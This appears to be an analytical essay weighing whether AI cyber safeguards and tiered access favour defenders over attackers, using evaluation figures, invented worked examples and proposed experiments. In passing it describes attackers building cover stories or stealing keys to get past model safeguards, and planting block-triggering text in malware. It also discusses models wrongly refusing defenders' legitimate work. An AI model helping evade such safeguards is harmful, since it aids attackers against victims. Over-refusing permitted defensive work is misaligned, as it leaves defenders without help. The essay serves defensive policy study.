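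Open release also disadvantages defenders who never use these models. Developers cannot recall the weights, monitor their use or fix their safeguards later, so each release permanently raises the minimum capability available to attackers. AISI sees the 4-to-7-month lag as time for defenders to prepare before that happens. An open model good enough to be a hospital's reliable fallback would also be more useful to someone attacking it.

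### The reply: cost, delay and detection

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if they don't stop every attacker. GTG-1002 had to build a cover story and then lost its accounts. Other attackers had to steal keys or settle for weaker models. Because the provider could see the activity, it could also warn victims, which it could not have done if the attackers had run an open model privately.

Guru and colleagues point to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as a way to keep defenders working while the company blocks attackers. If the vetting works, only approved defenders get a strong model with fewer blocks, which can remove much of the burden that safeguards place on them.

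ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how large the advantage could be when the work requires an exploit. A testing firm whose provider has lifted its blocks might score close to the 76% that leading closed models achieve, while an attacker limited to Kimi K3 would score about 32%. A small company on a default account with no open model ready might score almost nothing. Safeguards with verification could therefore put the testing firm ahead of attackers and leave the small company behind them, so both sides of the dispute could be right about different defenders.

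The reply is weakest for fast attacks. If a provider has a 10% chance of detecting an active campaign on any given day, it would detect about half of all campaigns within a week, but only about 1% of three-hour break-ins before they finish. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Banning them afterward protects only later victims.

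Applying for verification takes time, some legitimate testers don't qualify, and approved customers can still have requests blocked. Their accounts also become more attractive to thieves. The benefit to defenders is therefore smaller than the difference between the safeguards-off score and the open-weight score.

### What would decide between them

Neither side has measured attackers and defenders together. Several measurements would help.

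| Measurement | Result that favours the asymmetry argument | Result that favours the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time attackers need with a default account or an open model, compared with an unrestricted closed model | About the same | Much longer |
| What attackers do after a ban | Continue within days on another model, with little loss | Stop, slow down or spend weeks regaining access |
| Time from the first malicious request to detection | Usually longer than the attack | Usually short enough to interrupt it |
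| Wrong blocks and refusals for verified defenders | Still common in urgent work | Rare |
| Share of defenders who can get verified before they need it | Small | Large |

Providers already have the records needed to measure detection times and count many of the blocks. They can't see what a banned attacker does on a private machine, but incident responders sometimes recover attackers' tools and could report which models the attackers used. Bianco advises security teams to track their own refusal rates. If the teams published these rates, they would help show how often models refuse defenders' requests.

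A controlled trial could answer the first question more directly. Comparable teams of professional testers would attack the same simulated targets, some using a default account, some an open-weight model and some an unrestricted closed model. Other teams would investigate recorded intrusions using a default account, verified access or an open-weight model. The trial would need to record hours worked as well as success, because safeguards could double an attacker's time without changing the success rate if every team eventually finished.

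## Estimating defensive access from an offense score

Until someone runs a trial like that, a security team has to estimate what a model would do for it from results that other people got under other conditions. A simple formula shows which results the team needs. For a defender at access tier t, defensive access D is

D(t) = A(t) × S(t)

A(t) is the share of the defender's tasks that run to the end without a block or refusal, and S(t) is the share of those that succeed with the defender's own scaffold and budget. If 90% of a team's tasks run to the end and 60% of those succeed, the model succeeds at 54% of the team's tasks.

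This treats every stopped task as lost, but many teams have something to fall back on. If F(t) is the success rate of whatever the team does after a stop, the formula becomes

D(t) = A(t) × S(t) + (1 − A(t)) × F(t)

Hosted models blocked much of the analysis that Hugging Face's responders tried to do, so their A was low. Their F was high because they could run an open-weight model themselves. A small company with the same blocks and no second model would have had an F close to what its staff could do by hand.

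### Why both factors must come from the same tasks

Multiplying S from a test with safeguards off by A from a separate study of blocks gives the right answer only if the blocked tasks are no harder or easier than the others. They are usually harder, because a difficult task takes more requests, each of which could be blocked, and difficult security work often involves the exploits and malware that classifiers are designed to detect.

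The numbers in this table are invented. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard.

| Tasks | Run without a stop | Succeed with safeguards off | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard half | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 60% | 55% | 47% |

Someone who had only the two averages would multiply 60% by 55% and get 33%, well below the true 47%. The missing 14 points are the covariance of A and S, which measures how far they rise and fall together from task to task:

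average of (A × S) = average A × average S + covariance of A and S

Multiplying the two averages can also give an estimate that is too high. If the model succeeded on 20% of the easy-to-run tasks and 90% of the often-blocked ones, the averages would still multiply to 33%, but the team would complete only 19%. A penetration tester on a default account could face this problem, since the best models are good at writing exploits and the classifiers are meant to block that work.

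In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated attacks, 8% of runs under Defense Access were not blocked, and 67.6% of runs without safeguards succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate of 5.4% under Defense Access, but the measured rate was 8% because all four unblocked runs succeeded. That may be luck, but it could also be because easier runs are less likely to be blocked.

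Combining a budget from one study with a block rate from another causes a similar error. Suppose an agent without safeguards succeeds on 30% of tasks within 50 requests and on 50% within 200, and that the classifiers have a 0.5% chance of blocking each request. About 78% of runs that use 50 requests and 37% of runs that use 200 would avoid a block. Multiplying the success rates by these percentages gives 23% for the small budget and 18% for the large one, which wrongly implies that a larger budget reduces success.

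The larger budget would help, because an agent that succeeds early stops sending requests. The 30% of runs that succeed within 50 requests have at least a 78% chance of escaping, and the 20% that succeed later have at least a 37% chance. The true figure for the large budget is therefore at least 31%.

### A worked example with invented shares

Policymakers often want one figure for all defenders, which means averaging over tiers. The success rates below are from the Opus 5.5 test, as reported by Help Net Security. The share of defenders in each tier is invented, because Anthropic publishes no enrolment figures.

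| Access | Attack operations completed | Share of defenders (invented) | Share of systems protected (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default account | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Defense Access | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Red Team Access | 68% | 5% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 4.6% | 41.6% |

The first average counts every defender equally. The second weights each defender by the number of systems it protects, on the reasoning that a fix by a large software maker reaches everyone who installs it. One average is nine times the other, although both use the same model, safeguards and test results.

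Red Team Access contributes about three-quarters of the first average (3.4 of the 4.6 points) and nearly all of the second (40.8 of the 41.6), so both averages depend mainly on a guess about that tier's weight. An analyst with no enrolment data could defend almost any figure between the two. Someone worried about the typical clinic or school would choose the first set of weights, and someone worried about the security of widely used software the second.

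Neither average describes ordinary defensive work, because the success rates come from attack operations and default accounts already allow much defensive work, such as code review and alert triage. The permissions on a default account can also change while the offense score stays the same. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model's safeguards match Fable 5's, except that users at every access level can look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block users from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Opus 5 is also substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. A team that checks its own code would benefit from the new permission and lose little from the model's weakness at exploitation, but a test of exploit-building would measure only that weakness.

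Another example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Suppose 70% of a typical team's work is code review, patching and alert triage, and 30% is malware analysis and exploit validation. In the first group, 98% of tasks run at every tier, and 60% of those succeed. In the second group, 20% of tasks run on a default account, 90% under Defense Access and all under Red Team Access, and half of those that run succeed.

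| Access | Code review, patching, triage | Malware analysis, exploit validation | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default account | 59% | 10% | 44% |
| Defense Access | 59% | 45% | 55% |
| Red Team Access | 59% | 50% | 56% |

With the same two sets of weights as before, the averages are 46% and 52%. The choice of weights hardly changes the result because the tiers differ much less on this mix of work than on attack operations. But a single average for all defenders would hide how much the tier matters to some of them. For a laboratory that only analyses malware, moving from a default account to Defense Access would raise the success rate from 10% to 45%.

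### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing real customers at different tiers would not isolate the effect of safeguards, because they also differ in budget. Red Team customers need an Enterprise plan or the API, while an individual with Defense Access may have a personal subscription. In October, Anthropic let Pro subscribers use Mythos 5.1 only by buying extra credits, and let Max subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined before paying more. Red Team customers probably also have better scaffolds and more experienced staff.

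A crossed experiment avoids this by giving one model the same defensive tasks under every combination of safeguards, scaffold and budget. It could use five levels of safeguards: a default account, Defense Access, Red Team Access, production weights with classifiers off, and a version trained to refuse less, also with classifiers off. Testing each level with two scaffolds, such as a tester's own and an ordinary coding agent, and two budgets, such as 5 million and 50 million tokens, would make 20 combinations.

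With 100 tasks and three attempts at each, the experiment would need 6,000 runs. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so running the model would cost at most about $60,000 at that rate. Grading could cost more, because a specialist who needed 20 minutes for each result would take 2,000 hours to grade them all.

OpenAI's description of its trusted-access levels suggests some suitable tasks: secure code review, vulnerability triage, malware analysis, detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks) and patch validation. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, lists offensive capabilities alongside parallel defensive ones and recommends that developers evaluate both before deciding who gets access. Including matched attack tasks would also measure the error from assuming that attack results carry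 over to defence, which is the first bracket from the opening section.

The experimenters would record whether each run ended in a correct result, a wrong result, a block, a refusal or an exhausted budget. In a blocked run, the model might have refused the next request, so a low refusal count under default safeguards doesn't mean that it would have complied. The runs with classifiers off would reveal those refusals. The experimenters could also resume each blocked run from the same point with classifiers off. If 30% of the resumed runs succeeded, the classifiers had prevented the team from succeeding in those runs, and the rest would have failed anyway.

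Anyone making this estimate would also have to decide what counts as a successful defense. A patch that stops an attack by taking the website down would count under a loose definition, but not under a strict one that requires the service to stay available. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where teams attack each other's systems while keeping their own running. Under strict definitions, it found no statistically significant difference between defensive success and attackers' success at getting in. This doesn't prove that the two were equal, and the 15-minute limit was too short for most multi-stage attacks.

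The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt without standard methods of quality assurance, which attackers don't need. A tool that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for an attacker trying many targets but unusable for a power company that can't tell which answers are wrong.

Testing combinations of the conditions, instead of changing one at a time, matters because they can affect each other. Suppose that with classifiers off, a coding agent completes 40% of the tasks and the tester's scaffold completes 60%, but with default safeguards they complete 30% and 32%. The tester's scaffold adds 20 points in the first case and 2 in the second, perhaps because it takes the model further into tasks, where it meets more blocks. A team on a default account would greatly overestimate the scaffold's benefit if it relied on a study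 done with classifiers off.

Scaffolds may also change how often a model refuses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how scaffolds and question formats alter measured safety. He predicts that in tests of dangerous capabilities, information lost inside a scaffold will break up a harmful intent, so that the full intent no longer reaches the model. He gives the highest priority to extending the method to dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber work.

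Existing studies have filled in parts of this design, mostly with attack tasks.

| Condition varied | Model and tasks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, four levels | Opus 5.5 on simulated attacks | Defensive tasks, other scaffolds and budgets |
| Safeguards, two levels | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on coding and computer work | Malware, logs and other sensitive defensive work |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on hacking and exploit tasks | Defensive tasks, several levels of safeguards |
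| Budget | Several models on AISI's cyber tasks | Runs with classifiers on |
| Trained refusals | Three 2024 chatbots on students' defensive requests | Whether the answers worked |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on finding and reporting flaws | A default account |

The comparison of Mythos and Fable comes closest to measuring defensive access, since repairing software is part of defence. Fable did almost as well as Mythos on the repairs, but those tasks contain little of the attack material that triggers classifiers. None of these studies varies safeguards together with either scaffold or budget, so they don't show whether a better scaffold helps a team whose requests are often blocked.

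### Missing details in published evaluations

Readers can adjust a score for their own conditions only if they know how the test was run. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers report this information. They searched OpenAlex, an open research index, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and the researchers checked its output against 231 papers that two people had coded.

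The full text was available for 4,766 papers. The table shows how many of these stated each detail, counting only papers to which that detail applied.

| Detail | Papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

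Abstracts give even less detail. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, only 23 (2.2%) stated whether it was on. The share of full papers that gave every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

Some papers don't identify which model they tested. By the audit's rules, the best model tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

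The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capability index, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. To calculate this, the researchers assumed that most evaluations took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

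These papers are not dangerous-capability tests, and the rates probably don't apply to AISI's evaluations or the companies' system cards, which describe their methods in much more detail. The full texts also cover only a quarter of the papers and overrepresent medicine and education. A missing detail doesn't make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better model or better settings.

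They do illustrate how large the effect could be. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software repair test, they apply nine downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a simpler scaffold, and arrive at 9.9%. But they treat the nine effects as independent and multiply them, and only three come from direct measurements on that test, all of which also involve a change of model. They acknowledge both problems and present the result as an illustration. The calculation has the same weakness as multiplying a block rate from one study by a success rate from another.

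### What a report should state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could cover these in two sentences. The full list includes tools, scaffold and access method, but no item is specifically about classifiers, trained refusals or trusted access, so a cyber evaluation could satisfy the checklist and still leave a defender unsure whether the result applies to a default account.

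*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is closer to what a defender needs. It asks developers to list the elicitation methods for each test and describe the scaffold, tools and any fine-tuning. It also warns that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can make it perform worse, so a test of such a model may understate what the production weights could do.

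Testers should also report whose conditions their test resembles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed whether developers had shown that their elicitation matched the efforts of likely attackers. One developer scored 50% on this criterion because it listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use but did not connect them to any attacker's likely effort. A tester could add a sentence on whether the elicitation also matched the likely efforts of defenders.

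A score meant to inform both sides would need these fields:

| Field | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and which customers can use it | Crediting the public with a restricted model |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, trained refusals, access tier, test date, and what happens after a block | Reading a safeguards-off score as a product's score |
| Scaffold | Software, tools, internet access, and any source code or hints supplied | Expecting the same result from a plain coding agent |
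| Budget | Limit per attempt, number of attempts, how the score combines them, and average cost | Expecting a ten-attempt result from one attempt |
| Tasks | Attack or defence, what counts as success, and the number of different tasks | Treating repeated attempts as independent evidence |
| Endings | Correct results, wrong results, blocks, refusals and exhausted budgets, counted separately for each kind of task | Blaming the model for a block, or the classifier for a hard task |
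| Comparison | The attacker and the defender whose conditions are closest | Applying one score to everyone |

A tester with little money could start by repeating a sample of the tasks on a default account with an ordinary coding agent. Defenders would then have a second score on the same tasks and wouldn't need to multiply results from unrelated studies.

### Could the results help attackers?

One objection to publishing results by tier is that they could help attackers choose targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag in security, notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have time to exploit. It cites Herley's earlier conclusion that attackers rationally prefer targets where a successful exploit is likely to pay. Such attackers would value knowing which defenders get the least help from AI.

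Success rates for each tier are a poor guide to which companies to attack, because an attacker would also need to know which tier a particular company has. A public list of approved organisations would reveal more. A thief could use the rates to see which accounts are worth stealing, but Anthropic has already published a comparison of the tiers' success rates for Opus 5.5, and the tier descriptions make the ranking obvious.

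Details about what triggers a block are more dangerous to publish. An attacker who knew that certain text stops a model from analysing malware could put that text into the malware to stall the victim's investigation. STREAM allows developers to leave out details that could help attackers undermine safeguards if they share those details with at least one third party, such as a government institute. That rule would suit this case. A provider could publish block and refusal rates for each tier and broad type of task, and give the triggering prompts only to AISI or its American counterpart.

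Withholding the rates as well would hurt defenders more than attackers. A security team needs the rates before an incident, while it still has time to apply for a higher tier or set up an open-weight model. An attacker with a stolen key can find out what the key permits by trying it.
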